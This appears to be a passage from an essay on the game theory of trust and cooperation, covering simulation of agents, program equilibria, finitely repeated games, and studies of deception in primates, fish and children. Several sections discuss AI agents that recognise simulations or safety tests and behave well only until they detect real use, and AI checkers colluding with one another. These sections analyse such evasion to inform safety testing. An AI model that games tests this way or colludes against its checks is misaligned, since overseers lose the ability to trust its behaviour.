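Simulation can help both sides when the only obstacle is that one cannot trust the other. More precisely, suppose both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated party could publicly bind itself to one action before the other party chose. Then, except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that also leaves both better off. Alice and Bobble meet this condition because Bobble would bind itself to cooperate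 if it could.

In a zero-sum game, simulation can only help the simulator. Suppose two players each pick a number from one to ten, and the simulator wins if the numbers match. She wins one time in ten without simulation, and every time if she can simulate the other player without reducing her own payoff.

Simulation can also benefit only the simulated party. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, one action is best for the simulated player whatever the simulator does. The simulator expects that action, and her best reply gives her 2 and the other player 1. If she can simulate the other player first, that player does better by choosing a different action, because she will see the choice and adapt. Her best reply then gives her 1 and the other player 2. She may regret being able to simulate, even if nothing is deducted from her payoff for doing so and nobody forces her to do it.

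In the example where both lose, one person proposes a joint business to another that would earn each of them 100. The second person would keep her profits in an account protected by a password of four random letters. Her partner could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail, so he wouldn't try. But if he can cheaply simulate her choosing the password, he will know it. She foresees this and turns down the business, so both lose the 100 they would have earned. Stealing would raise his earnings from 100 to 200, so the partnership would survive if the simulation cost him more than 100.

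Alice is the one at risk, and because she can predict the assistant, she can deal with it safely. In the password example, the person tempted to cheat can predict his partner, which makes it unsafe for his partner to deal with him. The simulations are equally accurate in both cases, so knowing how well agents can predict one another isn't enough to tell whether they will cooperate.

A deal isn't always ruined when the party tempted to defect can predict what the other will do, though. Suppose that Bobble, before writing the assistant's instructions, could tell whether Alice was going to simulate the assistant. It would cooperate if she was and defect if she wasn't. If she kept trusting blindly one time in six, she would lose about $1,700 on average. But she could simulate every time and earn $18,000, more than she did before. Bobble gains nothing from knowing that a simulation is coming,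 as long as the simulation shows what the assistant will really do.

### An agent that knows when it is real

An assistant that could recognise a simulation would cooperate in it and then steal the real money. Alice would therefore learn nothing from a good result and would walk away again. She would be no better off if Bobble gave her fake code or changed the code after she tested it. Kovařík and colleagues list both as limitations.

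An agent that can't tell whether it is being simulated has to behave the same way in the simulation as in the real interaction. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an agent that can invest a user's assets, which is worth 1 to it, or steal them, which is worth 3. The user simulates the agent once and uses it only if it invests in the simulation. An agent that recognised the simulation would invest there, steal afterwards and get 3. If it can't recognise the simulation, it must choose a single probability x of investing. It passes the simulation with probability x and then expects x + 3(1 − x), so its overall expected payoff is x(3 − 2x). The best choice is x = 3/4, which gives it 9/8, only slightly more than the 1 it would get by always investing.

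Repeating the simulation strengthens the effect, as long as the agent doesn't remember the earlier runs. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that if an agent has any fixed chance of misbehaving, its chance of going undetected falls exponentially with the number of runs. With two simulations, an agent that invests with probability x has an expected payoff of x²(3 − 2x), which is highest at x = 1, so it never steals. If stealing were worth ten times as much as investing, nine simulations would be enough to deter it.

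Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, draw the same contrast for safety tests of AI systems. Tests that a strategic system can't distinguish from real use catch some misbehaviour and discourage the rest, but tests that it can recognise reveal nothing about what it will do later. Even a system that only partly recognises tests may evade them. If it sometimes gets an unmistakable sign that it is in real use, it can behave perfectly until then, and more tests won't expose it. Whether language models recognise tests therefore matters in practice.

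### An agent that tosses a coin

Alice's simulation also predicted any random choice the assistant would make. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, Alice can learn how likely a robot is to cooperate or defect, but not which it will do. The robot's owner, Bob, offers her a similar investment, and she can simulate the robot for $2,000. Payoffs are again in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

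| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose at first that partial trust isn't available. If Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates, he can do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice will still trust it after seeing the simulation. He can keep lowering the rate until she no longer expects to gain from trust, which happens at 100/120, or 83.3%. She would need a rate of 85% to recover the $2,000 she spent on the simulation, but that money is already gone when she decides whether to trust the robot. Because she can foresee this, she won't pay for a simulation. She must then either trust blindly or walk away, as in the original game, and she walks away.

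The simulation is perfectly accurate about the robot's disposition, but the deal still fails because Bob can set that disposition at the point where Alice is barely willing to accept it.

Giving Alice the option of partial trust solves the problem. For example, she could secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below 75/85, or 88.2%, she prefers partial trust to full trust. Partial trust is worse for Bob, so he doesn't lower the rate past 88.2%. At that rate, Alice expects to gain about $5,900 from full trust, which is enough to pay for the simulation.

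Alice is still tempted to skip the simulation and trust the robot partially, which tempts Bob to send a robot that always steals. Each is indifferent between these options when Bob sends the thieving robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. At those rates, Alice expects to gain around $3,400 and Bob around $17,200.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both sides if the simulated party sees the simulator's move before acting. If the robot knew which level of trust she had chosen, it could treat her badly whenever she chose a cautious option, which would make full trust look attractive by comparison even when it gained her nothing.

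The unpredictability that lets Bob's robot cheat a little without losing Alice's trust can also protect an honest partner from a thief. In the password example, a simulation can't reveal the password, because it doesn't exist until a random generator produces it.

### When both sides can look

If both parties are programs, each may be able to examine the other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs that read one another's code before choosing a move, and he called a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reports that McAfee described this program in 1984. In the giving game with b = 3 and c = 1, two copies of it earn 2 each. A player who submits a different program against it meets defection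 and earns at most 0.

This makes cooperation possible in a single round, but it breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

A program that simulates the other and copies its move would be more tolerant, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates and copies. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations runs 19 deep on average before one program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.15. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends this solution.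 With three or more players, the simulations can multiply without end, but the paper shows that programs can avoid this by sharing a source of random numbers.

The two agents can also watch a simulation together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that one joint simulation achieves nothing, because agents who have just watched it know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do next. The paper therefore lets the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance at each level that no further simulation runs. No agent can then rule out being in a simulation that others are watching. The situation is mathematically equivalent to a repeated game in which δ is the chance that another simulation runs. In the giving game, cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if that chance is at least one third. The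 folk theorem also applies, so unfair arrangements and mutual defection can be equilibria too.

Programs may not need full information about one another to cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, gave eight simple programs partial information about one another in a game with the same payoffs as the giving game. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident that its opponent was of a kind it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The jump may be so sharp partly because the set of programs was small and the confidence rule was fixed.

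It also matters what each player can see of the other's program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises its choice of program are those of the original game, which here means mutual defection. They also treat cooperation between the programs as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Such cooperation puts the people relying on those checks at risk, and they would be safer if the systems knew less about each other.

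## Can more memory and foresight undermine cooperation?

Foresight made the merchant honest when there was always some chance of another week. But thinking further ahead can leave both the merchant and the café owner worse off when they know which week will be their last. Suppose the café owner's lease runs out in ten weeks and both of them know it. They still play the giving game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each sees immediately what the other has done.

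### Ten rounds, reasoned backwards

In the tenth week, neither has any future business to lose. The merchant gains 1 by shorting the bag, and the café owner gains 1 by not paying. If both foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth week either, because nothing they do then can change what happens in the tenth. The same is then true of the eighth week, and so on back to the first. Backward induction is this process of reasoning from the last round to the first to find what a fully rational player would do now.

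Suppose each player carries the argument back a certain number of rounds from the last round. Each cooperates until the earliest round the argument has reached and then defects for the rest of the game, but starts defecting sooner if the other player defects first.

| Steps of reasoning by both | Rounds of cooperation | Payoff to each | Payoff to a player who goes one step further than the other |
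|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | – |

A player who goes one step further than the other gains 1. Once the other catches up, both have 2 less than before.

Philosophers have questioned whether the argument works. It implies that a rational merchant would not have filled the first nine bags, so if the merchant did fill them, it is unclear why the café owner should still use the argument to predict the tenth. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) replies that the argument holds if being rational includes how the players would act even after such a history, but stresses that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players.

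Natural selection can produce a similar decline without any reasoning, though perhaps slowly. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) simulated evolving populations. Defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

### Players who cannot count to the end

If the players cannot keep track of the rounds, the argument may not apply. Game theorists study this with finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton's current state determines its move, and that state and the other player's move determine its next state. The number of states measures how complex a strategy the automaton can carry out.

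A machine needs only two states to play tit for tat, one for cooperating and one for defecting. To cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, it needs ten states, because the partner does the same thing every time and the machine can track the round only by being in a different state in each. A machine with fewer than ten states would have to defect earlier or not at all. Defecting in the ninth round yields a total of at most 19, because the partner retaliates in the tenth, while cooperating throughout yields 20. Tit for tat on both sides is therefore an equilibrium if neither machine can have more than nine states, and both then cooperate in all ten rounds.

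The game theorist Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His later survey in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact conditions. Let T be the number of rounds and k any positive whole number. If T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the players randomise and their average payoff is within 1/k of what full cooperation would give. For k = 10, the average is at least 1.9 in the giving game.

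The upper limit is surprising, because a machine with T^10 states can easily count to T. Rubinstein (2021) explains in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* that the players use up the spare capacity by starting with a long string of moves, which serves as "a password to heaven". Following the string takes up so many states that the machines can no longer identify the point near the end at which defecting would increase their payoff.

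Neyman shows that once the machines' sizes grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection in every round. Extra capacity can therefore do no harm to cooperation over a very large range and then eliminate it.

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that limiting only one player can be enough to sustain cooperation. A small example suggests why. Suppose the café owner's machine has at most seven states and the merchant's has no limit. She plays tit for tat. He fills nine bags and shorts the tenth, and if she ever fails to pay, he stops filling bags for good. He earns 21 and she earns 17. She would like to stop paying in the ninth week, just before he cheats, but that would take nine states. Her machine can only time earlier defections, which would leave her with 15 or less,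 so she accepts being cheated once. Cooperation lasts until the tenth week because backward induction requires both players to keep pre-empting each other, and only the merchant can.

### Players who prefer a simple plan

Neyman's players use all the memory they have, but in the 1980s Ariel Rubinstein and Dilip Abreu studied players who want to use as little as possible. The game has no last round. Each player wants the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, prefers the one with the fewest states.

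The most familiar way to sustain cooperation is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. This can fail when players prefer strategies with fewer memory states. As long as both cooperate, neither uses the state for punishing, so one of them will notice this and drop it. The other can then cheat without being punished.

Rubinstein describes a pair of machines that avoid the problem by defecting against each other in the first round. Each starts cooperating only after the other has defected, and returns to defecting if the other defects again. Because the players must show that they can punish before they cooperate, neither can drop the punishing state without doing worse.

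In his 1986 paper, however, Rubinstein also required players to discard any state they eventually stop using. The opening show of force then disappears as well, and mutual cooperation is no longer possible in equilibrium. The players can only defect or take turns exploiting each other. Strict alternation in the giving game would earn each of them an average of 1 a round instead of 2.

So too little memory can undermine cooperation as well as too much, although the result depends on exactly how players value simplicity. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) prove that if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can choose machines at random, the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem is possible again.

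### A small doubt about the partner

Players with unlimited memory and foresight can also cooperate in a game with a known end if one of them thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit for tat. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*.

Suppose the café owner puts that chance at 10%, but the merchant is actually selfish and reasons perfectly. If he shorts a bag after she has paid, she learns that he is selfish, because a tit-for-tat merchant would never do it. Backward induction then applies to all the remaining rounds, and he earns nothing in them. Cheating is therefore worth at most 3 to him.

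As long as he fills the bags, she has good reason to keep paying. With n rounds left, she could pay until he first cheats her and then stop. She would earn 2n if he is a tit-for-tat player and lose at most 1 if he is not. Her expected total is at least 0.1 × 2n − 1, which is 9 when 50 rounds remain. If he copies her moves, his total can't fall far below hers, so with many rounds to go he does better by keeping his secret.

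With the giving game's payoffs, the proof implies that he is certain to play tit for tat while more than 2 + 5/q rounds remain, where q is the probability she assigns to his being a tit-for-tat player. That is 52 rounds if q is 10% and 502 if it is 1%. The number of rounds in which anyone defects is also capped, however long the game is, so in a long enough game almost every round is cooperative. The formula guarantees nothing for a ten-week game, but Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose and that cooperation may last much longer than the proof guarantees.

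The selfish merchant cooperates while planning, from the first week, to cheat her near the end if he gets the chance. Until then he misrepresents his intentions to his own advantage, which makes his honesty a form of tactical deception. She can't detect this from his record, because selfish and tit-for-tat merchants behave identically while many rounds remain. After 900 full bags in a game of 1,000 rounds, she should still think there is only a 10% chance that he is a tit-for-tat merchant. Even so, the arrangement is good for her, because she earns far more from those 900 weeks than she can lose in the week when he first cheats.

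She may cooperate even if she isn't deceived. Kreps and colleagues consider a case in which she has found out that he is selfish, but he isn't sure that she knows. He keeps up the act, and she pretends to believe it because she gains from it too. The same holds if he knows that she knows but she isn't sure that he does, and so on for higher levels of knowledge. Cooperation can survive until near the end unless his selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on indefinitely.

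The kind of doubt matters, though. If the only suspicion is that the other player may prefer mutual cooperation to cheating, both players must have it for cooperation to arise, and even then cooperation is just one of the possible equilibria.

James Andreoni and John Miller tested the tit-for-tat version in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well (*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

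### What people do as they gain experience

If backward induction describes how people learn, they should defect earlier as they play more games. In experiments, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that players defected earlier with experience, but Andreoni and Miller found that they defected later.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, largely resolved the conflict. They reanalysed data from five earlier studies and ran a new experiment in which people played 20 or 30 games, each with a different random partner. The games lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either fairly attractive ("easy") or risky and tempting to abandon ("difficult").

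They found that people were learning both to follow a consistent strategy and to defect earlier. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most came to use threshold strategies like those in the table above, which cooperate up to a chosen round unless the partner defects first. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted these strategies rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. This removed many haphazard early defections and made people look more cooperative. But among pairs who both cooperated in the first round, the first defection came earlier with experience. Leaving aside first-round defections, the most common round for the first defection moved earlier by only about one round every ten games.

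Embrey and colleagues also measured how much trust a first act of cooperation requires. They compared two plans, always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects, and calculated how likely the partner must be to follow the second plan for it to earn as much as the first. In the ten-round giving game, a chance of one in eighteen is enough. The required chances in their own games can be calculated from the payoffs.

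| Game | Chance required | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Of the games in the two middle rows, one is twice as long as the other, but both require the same trust, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it. This is some evidence against the common belief that people cooperate more in long games because they lack the foresight to reason back through so many rounds, although the experiment varied the length of the game and not the players' ability.

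It is less certain whether cooperation would eventually disappear. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. First-round cooperation stayed above 80% in the easy eight-round game, though it was still falling slowly, and dropped below 10% in the other three. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Defection moved earlier for several days and stabilised after about a week, and about 40% of players behaved as "resilient cooperators". Embrey and colleagues found only a limited effect when they removed the most cooperative people from their simulations, so the two studies differ on how much such people matter. The longer experiment is the better guide to what practised players do, because its results come from observed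 play rather than extrapolation from 30 games.

### Evolving larger brains

McNally and colleagues simulated players whose brains could evolve, whereas people in a laboratory bring roughly the same brain to every game. Each player was a small neural network that took both players' payoffs from the previous round as input and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten neurons for computation and up to ten more for memory. Mutation added and removed neurons, and every neuron slightly reduced the network's chance of reproducing. The simulation was run ten times for each of two games. In each run, a population of 50 networks evolved for 50,000 generations, with every network playing all the others.

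The simulations used two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the repeated snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the simulations, a driver gets 8 by sitting still while the other shovels, 5 if both shovel, 2 for shovelling alone and 1 if nobody does. A driver therefore does better to defect if the other cooperates, and to cooperate if the other defects. Even in a single round, some cooperation survives in equilibrium, at a rate of about 23% in the simulations.

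In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with more neurons cooperated less on average, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, the correlation was 0.009, which is too small to matter in practice. In both games, cooperation varied more in populations with more neurons, and its maximum level was higher.

These swings come from a cycle. When few networks cooperate, one that can respond to its partner's behaviour has an advantage because it can cooperate mainly with others that do the same. As such networks spread, cooperation becomes common. Networks that always cooperate then do just as well without the burden of extra neurons, so they spread too. But simple defectors can easily exploit them, as can cleverer networks that cooperate at first and then defect. Cooperation collapses, and the cycle can begin again.

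As strategies became more complex, selection also favoured other complex strategies that could beat them, and no single strategy drove this arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for extra neurons grew stronger as more networks used responsive strategies such as tit for tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when more than about half of all moves were cooperative. At lower levels of cooperation, the arms race began with less cooperative strategies that still responded to the partner's moves.

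The negative correlation is weak evidence that intelligence itself reduces cooperation. It accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, and the cycle suggests that the level of cooperation may partly determine intelligence. Selection for neurons was strongest as cooperation began to rise from a low level, while very cooperative populations made it possible for networks with hardly any neurons to spread. Responsive networks in this model also made more random errors than networks that always did the same thing, and those errors could have caused some of the defections. The larger swings are the more robust finding because they appeared in both games.

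### A known end and an open question about the partner

Foresight keeps the merchant honest in the open-ended relationship but leads him to cheat in the ten-week game. At δ = 0.9, the future of the open-ended relationship is worth 18 to him after the first week, the same as the remaining nine weeks of the ten-week game. By the tenth week, the open-ended future is still worth 18, but the ten-week game has no future value left. Foresight undermines cooperation in that game because both sides can see this drop coming.

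*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. But some kinds of extra capacity can still undermine cooperation when the ending is open. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, even with a known 99% chance of another round, language models cooperated less in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game when they could see more of the history. Training one model to reason about the future largely prevented the decline.

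If both players know when the game will end, doubt about the partner helps sustain cooperation, and greater insight may remove that doubt. A selfish merchant has reason to behave well for most of a long game because the café owner might take him for a conditional cooperator. If they could read each other so well that his selfishness became common knowledge, he would have no reputation to protect and both would defect from the first week. Insight short of common knowledge does less damage, since she can know he is selfish and still find it worthwhile to cooperate.

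## Do cleverer animals and people deceive more?

The simulated networks that evolved larger brains could defect but had no way to hide it, whereas living animals sometimes can. In one well-known case from Byrne and Whiten's collection, a young baboon came upon an adult female who had just dug up a root, and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the root. Tricks like this seem to require some intelligence, so one might expect cleverer species to use them more often.

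### Brains and recorded deception in primates

Byrne and Whiten surveyed experts on many primate species for cases of tactical deception, which they defined as normal behaviour that another animal would probably misread, to the first animal's advantage. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, compared these records with the size of the neocortex, the part that mainly makes monkey and ape brains unusually large. Their sample covered 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. Species with a larger neocortex had more recorded deception, even after Byrne and Corp allowed for how much observers had watched each species. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

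McNally and Jackson suspected that cooperation also affects how much a species deceives. In their game model, deceivers profit from conditional cooperators, so a species that cooperates in more ways should give deceivers more opportunities. They updated the records and assembled data on 24 species, from prosimians to apes. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point for each cooperative behaviour it shows: forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young.

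They then estimated how well this score and the neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain) each predicted deception when the other was held constant. They also corrected for the number of papers on each species and for kinship between species, since related species may behave alike only because their common ancestor did.

| Effect on recorded deception | Free-ranging animals only | Captive animals included |
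|---|---|---|
| Each further cooperative behaviour | 0.96 (p = 0.010) | 0.72 (p = 0.005) |
| Each unit of neocortex ratio | 0.83 (p = 0.20) | −0.04 (p = 0.93) |

In this table, p is the p-value for statistical significance, not the chance of detection. The coefficients refer to the logarithm of the deception rate plus one. If the logarithms are natural, a coefficient of 0.96 means that each additional cooperative behaviour multiplies the deception rate plus one by about 2.6. Using the volume of the neocortex instead of the ratio gave similar results.

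Brain size may still matter. The neocortex estimate for free-ranging animals has a standard error of 0.63, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest negative effect to a strong positive one. And if a larger neocortex enables a species to form coalitions, then holding cooperation constant hides any effect the neocortex has through cooperation. With 24 species, the effects of neocortex size and cooperation are very hard to separate.

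A bigger problem is that almost all the records are anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson accepted a case if the people who saw it believed it was deception. An observer who expects apes to be cunning will see more cunning in apes. Correcting for the number of papers accounts for how much people watched each species, but not for what they expected to see. Many of the tricks may also have nothing to do with cooperation. McNally and Jackson describe their analysis as initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test, and note that scoring cooperative behaviours as present or absent is crude.

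### Cleaner fish and their audience

Experiments can avoid the problem of anecdotes, and some of the best study the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a reef fish less than ten centimetres long. It eats parasites off other fish, called clients, but prefers to eat their protective mucus. Biologists call a bite of mucus "cheating". Brosnan and Bshary, in *Cooperation and deception* (2010), use "deception" only for behaviour that manipulates the partner, which a bite does not necessarily do. The client often jolts when bitten, so the cheating is open and other clients nearby can see it.

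Bshary and Grutter, in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), first showed that clients watch what cleaners are doing. Clients spent more time near a cleaner that was feeding on a model client than near one that was not. They then tested whether cleaners respond to being watched, using plastic plates as clients. The plates carried fish flakes in place of parasites, and prawn, which cleaners prefer, in place of mucus.

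Each cleaner faced two plates at once. For 12 of the cleaners, eating prawn from the first plate made both plates disappear, as if a watching client had swum off too. A cleaner that ate two flakes and then a prawn item from the first plate got three items in all, while one that moved to the second plate after the two flakes could get five. These 12 cleaners ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 trials out of 20, compared with 1.5 for 12 others whose second plate stayed even if they ate prawn from the first.

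The cleaners had days of practice, and perhaps many animals could learn the same feeding puzzle. Later work with live fish makes the result more convincing, because the cleaners needed no training. As soon as another client was visible in the next tank, they improved their service, and their clients jolted less often. They may still have learned the habit on the reef, where a cleaner has more than 2,000 interactions a day. *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating* reports that young cleaners also behaved more cooperatively after watching adults deal with model clients that fled when cheated.

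Cleaners may also deceive the clients that watch them. On a reef in Egypt, five of 47 cleaners bit larger clients far more often than the others did. In about half of their interactions with small clients, these five ate nothing and only stroked the fish with their fins. The next interaction after this stroking was more likely than usual to end with a bite. The stroking may make the cleaner look cooperative to larger fish, but five cleaners are a small sample, and the observations cannot show what attracted the victims.

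Cleaners also seem to consider what a partner can see. When a male and a female serve a client together, the male may chase or bite the female if she cheats. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, put a partition between the male and female in 12 pairs while the female fed from a plate. Females ate an average of 4.5 flakes before taking prawn when the partition was transparent, and 3.6 when it was opaque. The difference was larger for females with more punitive partners.

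Hiding did not protect the females, however. Males punished early cheating whether or not they could see it, perhaps because the females behaved differently afterwards. In a second experiment, females could choose where to feed. They preferred to be out of sight at first, but males punished them more for feeding there, and the preference reversed in later trials.

These fish do this without unusually large brains. Chojnacka, Isler and colleagues (2015), in *Relative Brain and Brain Part Sizes Provide Only Limited Evidence*, found that cleaner wrasse brains are about as heavy as expected for wrasse of their weight, though one region involved in social decisions is relatively large. Triki, Emery and colleagues (2020), in *Brain morphology predicts social intelligence in wild cleaner fish*, tested 40 females and examined the brains of 20. Those that served clients in the order best suited to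 their home reef had relatively larger forebrains. Cognitive capacity seems to help a cleaner choose its clients, but Triki and colleagues did not measure how often it cheated them.

The chance of meeting a client again may be more important than brain size. The bicolor cleaner wrasse is a close relative of the bluestreak and has a similar brain size for its weight, but it roams over large areas instead of keeping to one station. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the bicolor cheats more often than the bluestreak. The bicolor also cheats less in the core of its range, where it is more likely to meet the same client again soon. This comparison within one species is more informative, because two species can differ in many ways besides how much they roam.

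Pessina and colleagues found that both species cheat less as a visit goes on. A client with many parasites has a lot to gain by staying, so it tolerates a bite. Once it is nearly clean, it has little reason to tolerate another. Their model predicts this decline even if cleaner and client never meet again, so the client's ability to leave can be enough to give a cleaner reason to hold back.

### Teaching children about other minds

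Comparisons between species cannot show whether greater capacity *causes* more deception, but an experiment with children comes closer. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) started with 42 Chinese three-year-olds who had shown no ability to lie in a hiding game. The child hid a sweet in one of two places, and an experimenter who had not been looking asked where it was. The experimenter took the sweet if the child pointed to the right place, and the child kept it otherwise.

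Half of the children then had six training sessions about mental states, where they learned, for example, that someone who has not looked inside a box can be wrong about what it contains. The others had lessons about physical concepts. Afterwards, the first group began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and still did so more than a month later. The other group lied significantly less.

The random assignment makes this the best evidence in the section that understanding other minds can lead to deception. But the children were competing for a sweet, and they could win by lying without being punished. They presumably wanted the sweet before the training and lacked only the idea of how to keep it. The experiment shows that theory of mind gave them the ability to deceive, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would go on to deceive a friend who might stop playing with them.

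Two later meta-analyses suggest that the link is weak in ordinary circumstances. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai et al., 2021) and *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) both found a positive correlation of around 0.2. That accounts for about 4% of the variation among children in how much or how well they lie, depending on what the study measured.

### Intelligence in repeated dilemmas

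Almost all adults know how to lie, so intelligence might affect their conduct in some other way. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities since 1959. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a common admissions test. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores are university averages, not the players' own.

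Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested players with visual reasoning puzzles and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Each group then played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas among themselves, with changing partners. At δ = 0.75, both groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the higher-scoring groups rose to almost full cooperation while the lower-scoring groups declined. At δ = 0.5, the groups did not differ. The higher-scoring players cooperated more only when the future was important enough, so they were not simply kinder.

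The gap at δ = 0.75 came from small but persistent differences in how players responded to a partner's earlier cooperation. Lower-scoring players followed their own strategies less consistently, and such errors can reduce both players' earnings. Suppose the merchant and the café owner both play tit for tat in the giving game. If he shorts one bag by mistake, she withholds payment the next week, he retaliates the week after, and they keep alternating. Although neither meant to cheat, this halves what each of them earns.

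In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same researchers compared these separate groups with mixed ones. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall. Lower-scoring players gained more than higher-scoring players lost. Higher-scoring players were also less lenient in mixed groups than among themselves.

Proto and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of errors in mixed groups. Aoyagi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people became more lenient when information was unreliable. The results may differ because in the latter experiment the signals were wrong while the partner's move was often right. A partner who actually defects by mistake still causes a loss, and these losses add up for someone who forgives too many such mistakes.

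Because players could see every move, these experiments are good evidence only that intelligence helps people cooperate when cheating is certain to be detected.

### Lies that nobody can check

Ruffle and Tobol (2017), in *Clever enough to tell the truth*, studied nearly the opposite situation. They asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. For each point they reported, soldiers could leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday afternoon, so reporting a one as a six gained two and a half hours. Nobody could prove that any particular soldier had lied, but the researchers could estimate how much a group lied by comparing its average report with 3.5, the average expected from honest reports.

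Soldiers with higher military entrance scores were *more* honest on average. An entrance score may reflect more than reasoning ability, but Ruffle and Tobol found that higher scores on two measures of cognitive ability also predicted greater honesty among 156 civilians who rolled a die for cash.

Lying about a die roll takes no skill, so the experiment tests whether people are inclined to lie when they can do it safely. In the children's hiding game, nearly everyone presumably wanted to win, so the game tested who could work out how. The findings are therefore compatible, even though capacity is linked with lying in the hiding game and with honesty in the die experiment.

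It is less clear why the higher scorers were more honest. They may have cared less about the reward, been more suspicious that somebody was checking after all, or valued honesty for its own sake. The correlation is consistent with all three explanations, but only the last would make them trustworthy when the stakes were higher and they were sure nobody could find out.

### Does deliberation make people selfish?

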